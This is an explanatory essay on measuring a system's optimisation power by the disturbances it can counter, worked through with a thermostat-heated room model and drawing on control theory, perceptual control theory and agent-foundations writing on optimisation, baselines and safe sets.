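# Measuring a system's optimisation power by its capacity to counter disturbances

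## What is being measured, and a heated room as the running example

Optimisation power is the strength with which a system steers outcomes towards a target. A thermostat has some, and so do a bacterium swimming towards food and a person staying upright on a moving bus. Each keeps part of the world near a particular state while other influences, called disturbances, push it away. One way to measure a system's optimisation power is by the disturbances it can counter. This approach comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in machines and organisms, and from control theory, the branch of engineering used to design autopilots and heating systems. In agent foundations, the later study of what goal-directed systems are in general, Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) defined the term in bits.

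Suppose two thermostats each keep a room at 20 °C, one using a small heater on a mild day and the other a large heater through a storm, and the two temperature records are identical. We can't tell from the records alone which thermostat steers the world more strongly, or by how much. We would also need to know at least how hard the weather pushed each room's temperature, how hard each heater pushed back, and how much harder each heater could have pushed.

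Reaching a target is weak evidence of steering. William James illustrated this in 1890 with a comparison that Marken retells in *The Study of Living Control Systems*. Iron filings move to a magnet as reliably as Romeo moves to Juliet, but a card placed in between stops the filings, while Romeo finds a way over a wall. The two cases look alike without the obstacle, which is why many measures of steering begin by pushing the system away from its target.

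### The parts of a control loop

*An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook by Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini, names the parts of a feedback system using a house with a gas furnace. The room's temperature is the controlled variable. The disturbance is heat leaking through the walls and roof to the colder outside air, and wind and open doors increase it. A sensor in the thermostat reads the temperature, a controller compares the reading with the setpoint (the target) and computes a command, and the furnace, which is the actuator, carries it out. The arrangement is a loop because the furnace changes the temperature that the sensor reads next. The sensor, controller and actuator together make up the regulator, the part of the world credited with opposing the disturbance.

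The target can be a set of acceptable states rather than a single value. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) treats it this way, and gives the example of a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C.

A regulator can also work without a sensor, but it then counters disturbances less well. The textbook compares two designs for a car's cruise control set to 65 mph. The first sets the throttle from the desired speed alone. Engineers call this open-loop control, and such a policy is blind, meaning that its actions do not depend on what is happening. A 1% uphill grade slows this car by 5 mph. The second design reads the speedometer and opens the throttle in proportion to the error, which makes it closed-loop, or sighted. With the gains in the textbook's example, the same grade slows the car by only about 0.05 mph, which is 101 times less. The sighted car runs about 0.6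 mph slow even on the flat, because its throttle opens only in response to an error, so some error has to remain.

### The heated room

A simple model of a room has all of these parts and few enough numbers to work with by hand. Let x be the room's deviation from its set temperature in °C, so that x = −1 means one degree too cold. The deviation changes at the rate

dx/dt = w + u

where w is the disturbance and u the regulator's response, both in °C per hour. A disturbance of −1 would cool the room by one degree every hour if nothing opposed it. The regulator responds in proportion to the deviation, with 1 °C per hour for each degree, up to a limit:

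u = −x, but never above 2 or below −2.

The unit both heats and cools, like a reversible heat pump, and varies its output smoothly, unlike the textbook's furnace, which switches on and off.

If the room starts at its set temperature and a steady disturbance of −1 begins, the regulator does nothing at first because there is no deviation to respond to. As the room cools, the heating increases and the cooling slows. The room is 0.63 degrees below the set temperature after one hour and 0.95 degrees below after three. It settles at exactly one degree below, where the heating of 1 °C per hour cancels the loss. In general, a steady disturbance w smaller than 2 in size leaves the room at x = w. This standing error is the same fault that slows the sighted car on the flat.

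A steady disturbance of −3 is too much for the heater. After about an hour and six minutes, the room is two degrees below target and the heater saturates, meaning that further cooling brings no more heat. From then on, the temperature falls by 1 °C per hour for as long as the cold lasts. The duration of the disturbance also matters. If the same cold lasts only one hour, the room ends 1.9 degrees below target, just short of the point where the heater saturates, and then recovers.

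The model leaves out passive stability, which most real houses have. A passively stable system settles without sensing anything, as a ball rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. A real house loses heat more slowly as it gets colder, because the difference between inside and outside shrinks, so its temperature would settle somewhere even with the furnace off. In the model, w does not depend on x, and the room's temperature drifts when the regulator is off. Any return towards the set temperature therefore comes from the regulator. This simplifies the first calculations, but it makes the model a poor guide to buildings whose temperature is largely stable without a regulator.

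### Available and exercised power

Suppose the small heater has a limit of 0.6 °C per hour and faces a mild day of −0.5 °C per hour, while the large one has a limit of 2 °C per hour and faces a storm of −1.5 °C per hour. Their rooms would settle 0.5 and 1.5 °C below the dial setting, so the occupants turn the dials to 20.5 and 21.5 °C, which brings both rooms to exactly 20 °C. Franklin et al. call this correction common practice.

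The large heater is delivering three times as much heating as the small one, measured by its effect on the room. This is a comparison of exercised power, which is what a system has countered in the conditions observed. Available power is what a system could counter, and the large heater has about 3.3 times as much of it (2 against 0.6). The small heater is using a larger share of its capacity, 83% against 75%.

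Exercised power depends heavily on the weather. Here is what each heater does, with its dial left alone, under three steady disturbances.

| Disturbance (°C per hour) | Heater with limit 0.6 | Heater with limit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | settles 0.5 °C below the set temperature | settles 0.5 °C below the set temperature |
| −1.5 | saturates; room cools by 0.9 °C per hour | settles 1.5 °C below the set temperature |
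| −3 | saturates; room cools by 2.4 °C per hour | saturates; room cools by 1 °C per hour |

On the mild day, nobody could use the temperature record or the fuel bill to tell the heaters apart. Marken solves the equations of a control loop and finds that, when the loop works well and the target is constant, the output is nearly a mirror image of the disturbance. In the heated room, u = −w exactly once the temperature has settled and the heater is below its limit. A record of such a regulator's output is therefore mostly a record of the disturbances it countered. The regulator's limit shows up only when the regulator saturates and begins to fail.

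Measures that compare a regulated system with an unregulated one have the same problem. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, scores a regulator by how much simpler the system's output is with the regulator on than with it off, where "simpler" means that a shorter computer program could reproduce it. The score will be small if the output is already simple with the regulator off, so Ruffini advises choosing an output that isn't. A thermostat tested on a still, mild day would score badly however well it worked, because the room's temperature would be steady without it.

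Political theorists have debated the same distinction between having power and using it. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, discusses the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition, under which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Critics objected that, under this definition, A has power only when visibly exercising it, and later writers called this mistake the exercise fallacy. It would be the same mistake to call the large heater weak because little disturbed the room's temperature over the winter.

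Peter Morriss, another theorist of power, used the term "vehicle fallacy" for reducing power to the resources behind it. Reading the heater's power off its label, without considering the weather, is a move of this kind. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that there is no fallacy if one measures the resources in relation to their setting, as the power of money depends on how much everyone else has. The heated room supports Dowding's reply, up to a point. The heater's limit is expressed in degrees per hour rather than kilowatts, so it depends on the room as well as the heater. It is 2 °C per hour here, but would be 1 °C per hour in a room that takes twice as much heat to warm by a degree. Stated that way, the size of the heater gives some indication of which disturbances it can counter. The textbook's rule for sizing a furnace has the same form: the furnace must produce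 more heat than the house loses on the worst day.

Even a well-stated limit can overstate what a regulator can counter, because the power available also depends on the rest of the loop and on the target. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) applies the vocabulary of cybernetics to people and institutions as well as machines. Its account of capacity includes a system's physical power, how often the system can intervene, and whether its decision-making will actually use the power it has. The heated room falls short on the last of these, because the regulator runs the heater at full power only when the deviation reaches two degrees. If the occupants tolerate a deviation of at most one degree, the regulator never uses more than half the heater's power while the room is acceptable, and the steady disturbance it can hold off within that band is 1 °C per hour, not 2.

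### Entropy, mutual information, bits and nats

Several measures are expressed in units of information and rely on three ideas from probability. A probability distribution lists the possible outcomes and the chance of each, with the chances adding up to 1. For example, the weather in a given hour might be calm with probability 1/2, breezy with 1/4, windy with 1/8 and stormy with 1/8.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, or equally how uncertain someone is who knows only the distribution. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined it as

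H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the outcomes. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. For the weather above, H = 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits. Shannon used the same four probabilities for a source that emits letters. If all four kinds of weather were equally likely the entropy would be 2 bits, the most that four outcomes allow, and if every hour were calm it would be zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits, so the 1.75 bits are also 1.21 nats. Nothing but the unit changes.

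Temperature is a continuous variable, so its entropy depends on the unit of measurement, but differences in entropy do not. For a variable with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and standard deviation σ, the entropy is ½ log(2πeσ²), so halving σ lowers it by one bit. If the room's temperature has this distribution, a regulator that reduces its standard deviation from 2 °C to 1 °C removes one bit of variation.

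Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In the notation of *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011), it is

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Take a crude sensor that reports only "too cold" or "too warm". Each is true half the time, and one report in a hundred is wrong. Before the report the uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards 0.081 bits remain, so the report carries 0.919 bits about the room. The figures are Shannon's, for a noisy telegraph line. One might have guessed 0.99, but the receiver does not know which reports are the wrong ones. Shannon's check on the guess is to imagine a line so noisy that its output is a coin toss. Half the symbols would still arrive correct, and the line would carry nothing.

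Mutual information is symmetric, meaning that X gives as much information about Y as Y gives about X. A high figure for a heater and the weather therefore shows that the two are related, but not which one responds to the other. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) builds up these quantities slowly, with pictures, and assumes only basic probability.

The distinction between available and exercised power also applies to communication channels. A teletype with 32 symbols can send 5 bits per symbol, and Shannon calls the resulting maximum rate the channel's capacity. He adds that the actual rate can be lower, since it depends on the source feeding the channel. Similarly, a thermostat's sensor may be able to distinguish a hundred temperatures in a room that reaches only three of them.

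### Why there are several measures

How strongly a thermostat steers can be measured in several ways. One is the largest push it can withstand, in °C per hour. A second is how many kinds of push it can meet with a suitable response, which is a matter of variety, the cybernetician Ross Ashby's term for a count of distinguishable states or moves. A third is how much the regulator gains from its sensor's information, compared with the best policy that doesn't use it. A fourth is how much variation returns to the room when the regulator's responses are frozen. A fifth, which Yudkowsky measures in bits, is how unlikely such a good result would have been without the regulator. These measures can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. A powerful furnace that is either on or off can withstand a larger push than a weak one with ten settings, but it has a suitable response to fewer kinds of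 push.

Part of the disagreement is over what optimisation is. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) looks at robustness, meaning how many ways and how severely a system can be disturbed before it stops heading for its target. Flint contrasts this with Yudkowsky's approach, which is based on how improbable the outcome is. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley has a little robustness, since it recovers from a nudge. Add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, and the system can also recover from a barrier across the slope. Without a barrier, the ball ends in the same place whether or not the robot is there, so a measure based only on the final position detects the robot's contribution only when there is a barrier.

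Whether one scale could measure all of this is an open question. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, mattmacdermott (2023) points out that information was also a vague notion until Shannon gave it a unit that works in every setting, and asks whether the same could happen for optimisation. People who test heating controls already use a range of performance indicators, which IBPSA's guide for building controls, *Additional KPI Specification and Calculation*, sorts into five groups covering energy, the controller, the system, disturbances and the occupants.

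## Choosing the variable, the disturbances and the baseline

All of these measures require someone to decide which quantity the system controls, which disturbances to test it with, and what to compare the result with. The first decision seems trivial for a thermostat because its makers say what it is for, but nobody has specified this for an animal. The other two decisions are open even for a thermostat, and changing them can multiply a system's score several times over or reverse the ranking of two systems.

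### Finding the controlled variable

Watching a system respond does not show what it controls. A small heater placed next to a thermostat's sensor makes the furnace cut out, which suggests that the system controls temperature. But Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, points out that the system would respond the same way if it controlled something else, such as humidity. Warming air lowers its relative humidity, so the heater disturbs both quantities.

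Perceptual control theory, which the engineer William Powers began developing in the 1950s, treats behaviour as action that keeps some perceived quantity near an internal target. Its main experimental tool is the test for the controlled variable. Marken (2013), in *Taking Purpose into Account in Experimental Psychology*, gives the steps:

1. Guess the variable, if possible as a formula.
2. Apply disturbances that would move it if nothing controlled it.
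3. Measure how far it actually moves.
4. If it moves about as far as predicted, drop the guess and return to step 1.
5. If no disturbance has its predicted effect, accept the guess.

The conclusion that a system controls a variable is provisional, because an untried disturbance might still move the variable without being countered. To test whether the system controls temperature or humidity, an experimenter would disturb each while holding the other constant, for instance by adding moisture to the air at a constant temperature.

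In the heated room, a steady push of −0.5 °C per hour for ten hours would cool an unregulated room by 5 degrees. The regulated room cools by only 0.5, a tenth of the prediction, so temperature passes the test as a controlled variable. The push should be gentle. A push of −3 °C per hour for ten hours would cool the unregulated room by 30 degrees. It cools the regulated room by 10.9, more than a third of the prediction, because the heater saturates after about an hour. With a still larger push, temperature would hardly seem controlled at all.

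The prediction also has to include any passive stability. Suppose the walls of a different room remove a quarter of any deviation per hour. The push of −0.5 would then cool the room by 1.8 degrees in ten hours without the regulator and by 0.4 with it, so the regulator reduces the cooling by a factor of 4.6. Someone who forgot the walls would predict 5 degrees of cooling without the regulator and report a factor of 12.5.

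Many quantities fluctuate all the time, and for these Powers (1989), in *Living Control Systems*, compares variances (squared standard deviations) in a number called the stability factor:

S = 1 − √(V_exp / V_obs)

V_obs is the observed variance, and V_exp is the variance expected if the system's actions were unrelated to the disturbance. S is zero when there is no control, negative when the actions steady the variable, and positive when they make it less steady. If the expected standard deviation is 10 and the observed one is 1, the variances are 100 and 1, and S = 1 − √(100/1) = −9. The standard deviation has shrunk by a factor of 1 − S, which here is 10.

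To get V_exp, Powers adds the variance that the disturbance alone would cause to the variance that the system's own actions alone would cause. In the online tracking demonstration *Nature of Control*, Marken (2014) instead divides expected by observed variation, so that 1 means no control, and uses "expected" to mean what would have happened if the person had done nothing. A good controller's actions mirror the disturbance and so vary about as much, which makes Powers's expected variance roughly double Marken's for the same performance. In the example above, about 50 of the expected 100 would come from the disturbance and 50 from the actions. Compared with doing nothing, the standard deviation has fallen from 7.1 to 1, a factor of 7 rather than 10.

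Powers tried the test on people at a screen. Four short bars, or cursors, moved up and down side by side, and a computer applied a separate slow random disturbance to each. One handle moved all four by equal amounts, two of them in the opposite direction to the other two. Powers asked the subject to pick any cursor and hold it steady. The subject could see and affect all four cursors, so Powers used the stability factor to tell which one the subject had picked. It was typically between −4 and −9 for a controlled cursor. For the others, it scattered around zero on short runs and came close to zero on ten-minute runs. When Powers covered the chosen cursor with a cardboard strip, the subject stopped controlling it, while covering the others had no effect. Every use of the test should include this last check, because a system can only control what it senses.

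Choosing the cursor most correlated with the handle would have identified the wrong one. The handle's correlation with the controlled cursor was normally below 0.1, since a well-controlled cursor hardly moves, while its correlations with the uncontrolled cursors ranged from 0 to 0.8. Its strongest correlation, normally above 0.99 in absolute value, was with a disturbance the subject couldn't see. Powers describes these experiments only in general terms and gives typical values for practised subjects, so the results show a large effect but not how much people differ.

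The average error is also a poor guide when the target is unknown. *Nature of Control* invites users to hold the cursor about an inch to the right of the marked target. Their error from the marked target is then large, around 100 pixels, but so is the ratio of expected to observed variation, because they are controlling the cursor well around their own target. Similarly, a room that stays within a tenth of a degree of 17 °C all winter probably has a good thermostat that the owner has set low to save money.

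Bell (2014), in *Behavioral Variability in the Service of Constancy*, applies the same reasoning to rats guarding food. When one rat tries to steal another's food, the owner swings away. Earlier researchers had described the swing as a response whose angle depended on circumstances such as the quality of the food. Bell and a colleague guessed that the owner controls its distance from the robber. They tracked seven owners, each with a dominant and a subordinate partner and with two kinds of food. In each situation, the distance varied much less than the angle. The owner's movements were correlated with the robber's, but the distance was not. Crickets guarding food showed the same pattern. This is good evidence, though weaker than Powers's, because Bell compares the variability of distance with that of other quantities, not with a prediction of how much the distance would have varied if the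 owner had ignored the robber.

Guesses can also fail the test. According to one theory, people running to catch a ball move so that its image traces a straight line across the eye. Marken describes how Shaffer and colleagues tested this in 2004 with Frisbees, which fly irregularly. The optical path bent, so the catcher was not keeping it straight. Shaffer's group then proposed that catchers control a path made of several straight segments. That guess is harder to reject, since enough short segments will fit any curve. Bell also cites the same study as evidence that dogs and humans do keep the path straight. Stating the guess as a formula in advance, as recommended in the first step, prevents this sort of dispute.

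### Choosing the disturbances

Once the variable is known, the score depends on which disturbances the tester applies. Flint's definition of an optimising system in *The ground of optimization* offers a way to describe them. Such a system tends to move from any of a large set of configurations, the basin of attraction, into a smaller target set, and keeps doing so when perturbed on the way. A configuration is the physical arrangement of everything involved, including any regulator. Builders at work on a house form an optimising system with their materials, because if someone removes a wall overnight, they put up another. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimising system, because moving one changes where they all come to rest.

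A later reviewer of the essay objects that the clause about perturbations is redundant, because a system that is pushed but stays inside its basin will, by definition, still reach the target. The reviewer adds that this is the standard idea of an attractor from dynamical systems theory. Both points seem right, and they help with measurement, since we can find which pushes a system can counter by measuring how far its basin extends in each direction.

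This only works for pushes that move the system once and then stop. A push that continues can eliminate the basin. In calm weather, the heater with a limit of 2 °C per hour and the one with a limit of 0.6 will both bring the room back from any temperature, so both basins are unlimited. A steady disturbance of −1.5 °C per hour is too strong for the small heater but not for the large one. A time limit would also distinguish them. If the room starts 10 degrees too cold, the large heater brings it within one degree of the set temperature in 4.7 hours, and the small one takes 15. Flint suggests adding a time limit to the definition for a different reason, that every system eventually runs out of power.

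A basin is easy to overestimate. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly takes a small step downhill on the function (x² − 2)². The program fails from some guesses, although Flint says it will reach the right answer even if the guess is overwritten with any number the computer can represent. If the new guess is −1, the program settles on −1.414, whose square is also 2. If it is 30, the next guess is about −78 and the guesses grow without limit. With the step size in Flint's code, the program recovers from any positive guess up to about 15.8, but not from every guess beyond it. Testing only small changes around 1.4 would not reveal these failures.

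Flint compares optimising systems along three dimensions. One is robustness, introduced earlier. The other two are duality and retargetability:

- **Duality** is how clearly one can separate the part that does the optimising from the part that it optimises. A robot moving a vase scores high. A tree scores low, because it grows towards its full size, even after someone cuts through the trunk, without any one part being in charge of the growth.
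- **Retargetability** is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target. Changing a few memory cells would send the vase somewhere else. No such change will make a ball roll to a different place, and a tree would need the same genetic change in all of its cells.

Only robustness measures how strongly a system steers. It depends on how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand and how large they can be, and Flint gives no rule for combining the two. The earlier example of the ball in a valley, with and without the robot, shows what happens when a tester simply counts successes. Suppose the tester tries ten disturbances of each kind, and the barriers are high enough to stop the ball but not the robot.

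| Ten disturbances of each kind | Ball alone reaches the bottom | Ball with robot reaches the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Nudges to the ball | 10 | 10 |
| Barriers across the slope | 0 | 10 |
| Memory faults that reverse the robot's goal | 10 (no robot to affect) | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 20 |

With nudges alone, the two systems tie. Adding barriers puts the robot ahead 20 to 10. Adding memory faults produces another tie, because they make the robot carry the ball uphill. The last row illustrates Flint's point that the robot brings new ways for the system to break. The totals mean little without the list of disturbances, and a tester could choose that list to make a preferred system win.

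Marken found a similar tie between two models of a person's behaviour and broke it by adding a disturbance. The participant had to move a cursor to an upper target when it turned blue and to a lower one when it turned yellow. One model treated the colour as a trigger for a movement. The other treated the participant as controlling the cursor's position, with the colour setting the target. Each accounted for 91% of the variance in the mouse movements. When the computer also pushed the cursor around at random, the trigger model accounted for only 47% of the variance, while the control model still accounted for 87%.

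Flint's definition also seems to exclude optimisation that happens in one step. A program can find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by working out a formula for the slope and solving for where the slope is zero. The program has no current guess to improve, and if someone corrupts an intermediate result, the answer comes out wrong. Yet it finds the minimum as surely as gradient descent does. One could defend the definition by counting the computer's initial memory as the starting configuration and the calculation as the path to the target, but the program still wouldn't recover from disturbances along that path.

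Varying when the disturbance arrives solves this measurement problem. The one-step program finds the new minimum if the function changes before it starts, but not if the function changes halfway through. A test that disturbs systems only while they run would therefore wrongly give the program a score of zero.

### Drawing the boundary

Flint's definition applies to a whole closed system, but scoring a regulator requires separating it from the rest of the system. Flint doubts that there is always a right way to do this. For example, a car can't move without its fuel pump, but it would be odd to say that the pump is what moves the car.

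In the heated room, a tester could reasonably draw the regulator's boundary in several places. A power cut is an outside disturbance that the regulator fails to counter if the regulator is just the thermostat and the heat pump, but an internal breakdown if it includes the electricity supply. In the second case, the tester might leave the power cut out, as with the robot's memory faults. The boundary could also include the occupants, who turned up their dials earlier to remove the standing error. If it does, the large heater's room stays at exactly 20 °C during the storm, whereas the regulator without them is 1.5 degrees off. A comparison between two regulators is fair only if the boundary is in the same place for both.

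### Choosing the baseline

The baseline is what would have happened without the regulator, which could mean at least five things. The regulator could be absent, idle, acting at random, blind (acting without information about the weather), or fixed at one setting. Suppose the disturbance is a steady −0.5 °C per hour on half of all nights and −1.5 °C per hour on the other half. Each night lasts ten hours, and the room starts at the set temperature. With the regulator working, the room ends the night either 0.5 or 1.5 °C too cold, an average error of 1 °C. The table gives the average error under each baseline.

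| Baseline | What happens to the heat pump | Average error after ten hours (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Someone takes it out | 10 |
| Idle | It is off, but its electronics warm the room by 0.1 °C per hour | 9 |
| Random | Each hour, a coin toss selects full heating or full cooling | 10.8 |
| Blind | It runs at the best constant output | 5 |
| Frozen | It stays at 0.5 °C per hour, its output once a mild night has settled | 5 |

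The regulator therefore reduces the error by a factor of 5 to nearly 11, depending on the baseline. The factor also depends on how each baseline is defined. If the coin chooses between full heating and nothing, the random baseline falls from 10.8 to 5.2. If the output freezes at the start of the night, when it is zero, the frozen baseline rises from 5 to 10. Powers's expected variance belongs near the random row because it assumes actions of the usual size that are unrelated to the disturbance.

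The choice of baseline determines which contribution is measured. Removing the heat pump shows what the whole device contributes, including its ability to produce heat. The blind baseline keeps the heat and some knowledge of the climate, so comparing the regulator with it shows what the regulator gains by responding to the particular night. Later sections give the theory of the blind baseline and the mathematics of the frozen one.

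The choice of baseline can reverse a ranking. Suppose the same regulator runs in two houses. Each night brings a disturbance of −1.5 in the first house, and of −1 or +1 with equal chance in the second. The regulator leaves errors of 1.5 and 1 degree, compared with 15 and 10 without it. It therefore removes 13.5 degrees of error in the first house and 9 in the second, and appears to do more in the first. But a heater set permanently to 1.5 would keep the first house exactly on target, so the regulator does 1.5 degrees worse than that baseline. In the second house, no constant setting beats leaving the heater off, so the regulator's advantage is still 9 degrees. The comparison also changes if the errors are divided instead of subtracted, because the error without the regulator is 10 times the error with it in both houses.

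Removing the regulator can also mislead when something else would take over. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes a fairly good Go player who doesn't know that the champion Shin Jinseo is standing behind them, ready to play their moves if they start to play badly or vanish. Removing the player makes their side more likely to win, so by this baseline the player has been optimising to lose. A heat pump with a better backup unit would get the same absurd result. Two possible remedies are to disable the backup in both runs, or to leave the player in place and disturb the game. Flint's definition takes the second approach, and the example's author thinks it therefore handles the case correctly, though perhaps only if the opponent is weaker.

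Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, raises a more basic problem. Yudkowsky once described being driven to the airport by a friend through an unfamiliar city, unable to predict any of the turns but confident of the destination. A natural baseline for the friend's steering is a car that turns at random at each junction. But the passenger expects the car to reach the airport whichever way it turns, and compared with that expectation the friend achieves nothing. To get the random baseline, one has to forget that the friend is trying to reach the airport while remembering everything else about the city. Demski doubts that there is a general recipe for this, because it requires knowing where the agent is before measuring it. One could then use the comparison to check agents already identified, but not to find them.

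A controlled experiment can supply the baseline without any selective forgetting. An experimenter can record what happens in a messy room with a robot in it, then recreate the same mess and record what happens without the robot. This is practical for heating controls, which can be tested in a chamber that repeats the same weather. It answers Demski's worry about how to imagine the world without the agent, because the experimenter can observe that world instead. It does not answer the worry about finding the agent, because the experimenter still has to decide that the robot is the thing to remove. The method also can't be used for a person's career or a national economy, because nobody can run either one twice.

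### What a reported score must state

A reader can only interpret or reproduce a score that comes with the following details. The examples are for the heated room.

- **The controlled variable and its target**, with the evidence that the system controls it: deviation from the set temperature in °C, which moved a tenth as far as predicted under a gentle push.
- **The boundary of the regulator:** the thermostat and heat pump, without the occupants or the electricity supply.
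- **The disturbances**, with their kinds, sizes, timing and frequency, and any that the tester left out: steady pushes of −0.5 and −1.5 °C per hour, equally common, starting when the night starts, with no power cuts.
- **The time allowed:** ten hours.
- **The baseline**, precisely enough for someone else to run it: the best constant output for someone who knows how common each kind of night is but not which kind tonight will be.
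- **The calculation:** the average size of the error at the end of the night, with the baseline's 5 degrees divided by the regulator's 1, which gives 5.
- **Whether the score is for exercised or available power:** exercised, since the heater never reached its limit on these nights.

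## The largest disturbance a system can hold off

The most direct measure of available power is the largest disturbance under which the controlled variable stays within a stated band. It has the same unit as the disturbance, which is °C per hour for the heated room, and can be calculated without assuming how often each kind of weather occurs.

In the original room, the largest disturbance the heater can hold off is 2 °C per hour if the occupants accept a deviation of 2 °C, and 1 °C per hour if they accept only 1 °C. An integrator, covered in a later section, would remove the steady error that causes the lower figure. Partial success doesn't count under this measure, so the saturated heater fails against −3 °C per hour even though it still prevents about 19 of the 30 degrees of cooling that ten hours would bring.

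The same figures hold when the weather varies. At the edge of the band, the heater pushes back at least as hard as any disturbance within the limit, so the temperature can't cross the edge however the disturbance varies. A steady push is therefore the hardest test for this room. But a heater that responds slowly can fail against a push that comes and goes, even if it could hold off a larger steady one.

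### What the heater, the law and the walls contribute

Three things decide the result: the actuator, the passive stability of the room, and the control law, which is the rule that turns a deviation into a command. To see all three, give the room walls that return 0.1 °C per hour for each degree of deviation, and let the regulator respond with k °C per hour for each degree, up to its limit of 2. For a band of b degrees either side of the target, the largest tolerable disturbance is

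w_max = 0.1b + (kb or 2, whichever is smaller)

With a band of 1 °C and the original law, k = 1, the room can hold off 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 °C per hour. Doubling k to 2 raises this to 2.1 °C per hour with the same heater. Increasing k beyond 2 has no further effect, because the heater is already at full output when the room reaches the edge of the band.

| Band (°C either side) | Walls alone | With heater, k = 1 | With heater, k = 2 |
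|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The law matters only for narrow bands. For very wide bands, the walls matter as much as the heater, so a tester who reported 4 °C per hour as the regulator's own power would be including the walls' contribution.

Whether to report 1.1 or 2.1 depends on the question, since 1.1 describes the regulator as installed and 2.1 describes the best that any law could do with this heater in this room. Fang, Lin and Shamash (2005), in *Disturbance tolerance and rejection of linear systems with imprecise knowledge*, compute both kinds of figure for a broad class of systems. They first find the largest disturbance the system tolerates under a given law, then search for the gains that make this disturbance as large as possible. The first figure is the right one for a thermostat with a fixed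 law, but the second may be a better indication of what an animal that can learn a better law could eventually withstand.

### Limits of energy and duration

So far the heater could run forever. Suppose instead that it has only enough fuel to warm the room by 6 °C, which lasts three hours at full output. Suppose also that the room again has no walls, starts on target, and has an allowed band of 1 °C. A steady push of size w lasting T hours would cool the unheated room by wT degrees. The heater can offset at most 2T degrees of this, and never more than 6, while the band absorbs one more. With the best possible law, the largest w the heater can hold off is therefore (2T + 1)/T or 7/T, whichever is smaller.

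| Duration of the push | Limit set by power (°C per hour) | Limit set by fuel (°C per hour) | Largest tolerable push (°C per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 hours | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 10 hours | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 24 hours | 2.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The heater's power limits how large a push it can counter when the push lasts less than three hours, and its fuel supply sets the limit for longer pushes. A bigger burner would help only with the short ones. Without refuelling, the heater can't counter even a weak push indefinitely. Putting the walls back would let the room withstand 0.1 °C per hour forever, but that is passive stability and doesn't count towards the regulator's optimisation power.

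Operators of electricity grids face the same problem with many devices at once. When supply falls short, a fleet of batteries has to deliver the missing power until the shortfall ends. Evans, Tindemans and Angeli, in *A Graphical Measure of Aggregate Flexibility for Energy-Constrained Distributed Resources*, give an exact test of whether a fleet can do it, assuming that no device recharges in the meantime. For a request of P(t) kilowatts at each time t, they define

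E(p) = ∫ max(P(t) − p, 0) dt

This is the energy that the request requires above the power level p. It equals the request's total energy at p = 0 and falls to zero at the request's peak power. The fleet's capacity curve comes from applying the same formula to the fleet's combined output when every device runs at full power until it is empty. The fleet can meet a request if and only if the request's curve is nowhere above the capacity curve.

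Evans and colleagues compare three fleets in their own example. The last two columns of this table show how each fleet handles a short, high demand and a longer, moderate one.

| Fleet | Devices | Total energy and power | 20 kW for 1 hour | 10 kW for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108 kWh at up to 4 kW; 36 kWh at up to 18 kW | 144 kWh, 22 kW | Yes | No |
| B | 104 kWh at up to 13 kW | 104 kWh, 13 kW | No | Yes |
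| C | 90 kWh at up to 8 kW; 54 kWh at up to 14 kW | 144 kWh, 22 kW | Yes | Yes |

Fleet A has more energy and more power than B, but it can't deliver 10 kW for eight hours. Most of its energy is in a device that can release only 4 kW. The other device would have to supply the remaining 6 kW, which takes 48 kWh, but it holds only 36 kWh. The curves show the same shortfall. Above 4 kW, the request requires 48 kWh, while the fleet's capacity curve at that point is 36 kWh.

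C's curve is never below A's or B's, so C can meet any request that either of them can. The curves of A and B cross, so neither fleet is stronger overall, and ranking them by a single number would mean giving some requests more weight than others. The heater with its fuel store is a fleet of one device, and its capacity curve falls in a straight line from 6 °C of heating at zero output to zero heating at an output of 2 °C per hour.

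A capacity curve describes what the hardware could do under the best law, which here means using first the devices that could run longest at full power. In a simulation with 10,000 devices, Evans and colleagues found that this law kept up with demand for 16.3 hours, while two simpler laws failed after about 13. The curve can ignore the order in which high and low demands arrive because it assumes that devices do not recharge. If a store refills during lulls, it can supply more energy over several short shortfalls than over one long one, and the curve would understate its capacity.

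### Safe sets

Control theory generalises the tolerable band to systems with many variables. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) uses the standard definition. A set of states is *robust control invariant* if some control law, using only responses the actuator can make, keeps the system in the set forever, from any starting point in the set and against every sequence of disturbances within a stated limit. Each response can depend on the current state but not on the coming disturbance.

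The search for the largest such set inside a band starts with the whole band. It removes every state from which some disturbance could push the system out in one step, whatever the regulator did. It then treats the remaining states as the new band and repeats until there is nothing more to remove. If no states remain, no law can hold the system in the band. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) describes the removed states as those from which disturbances can force the system into the unsafe region.

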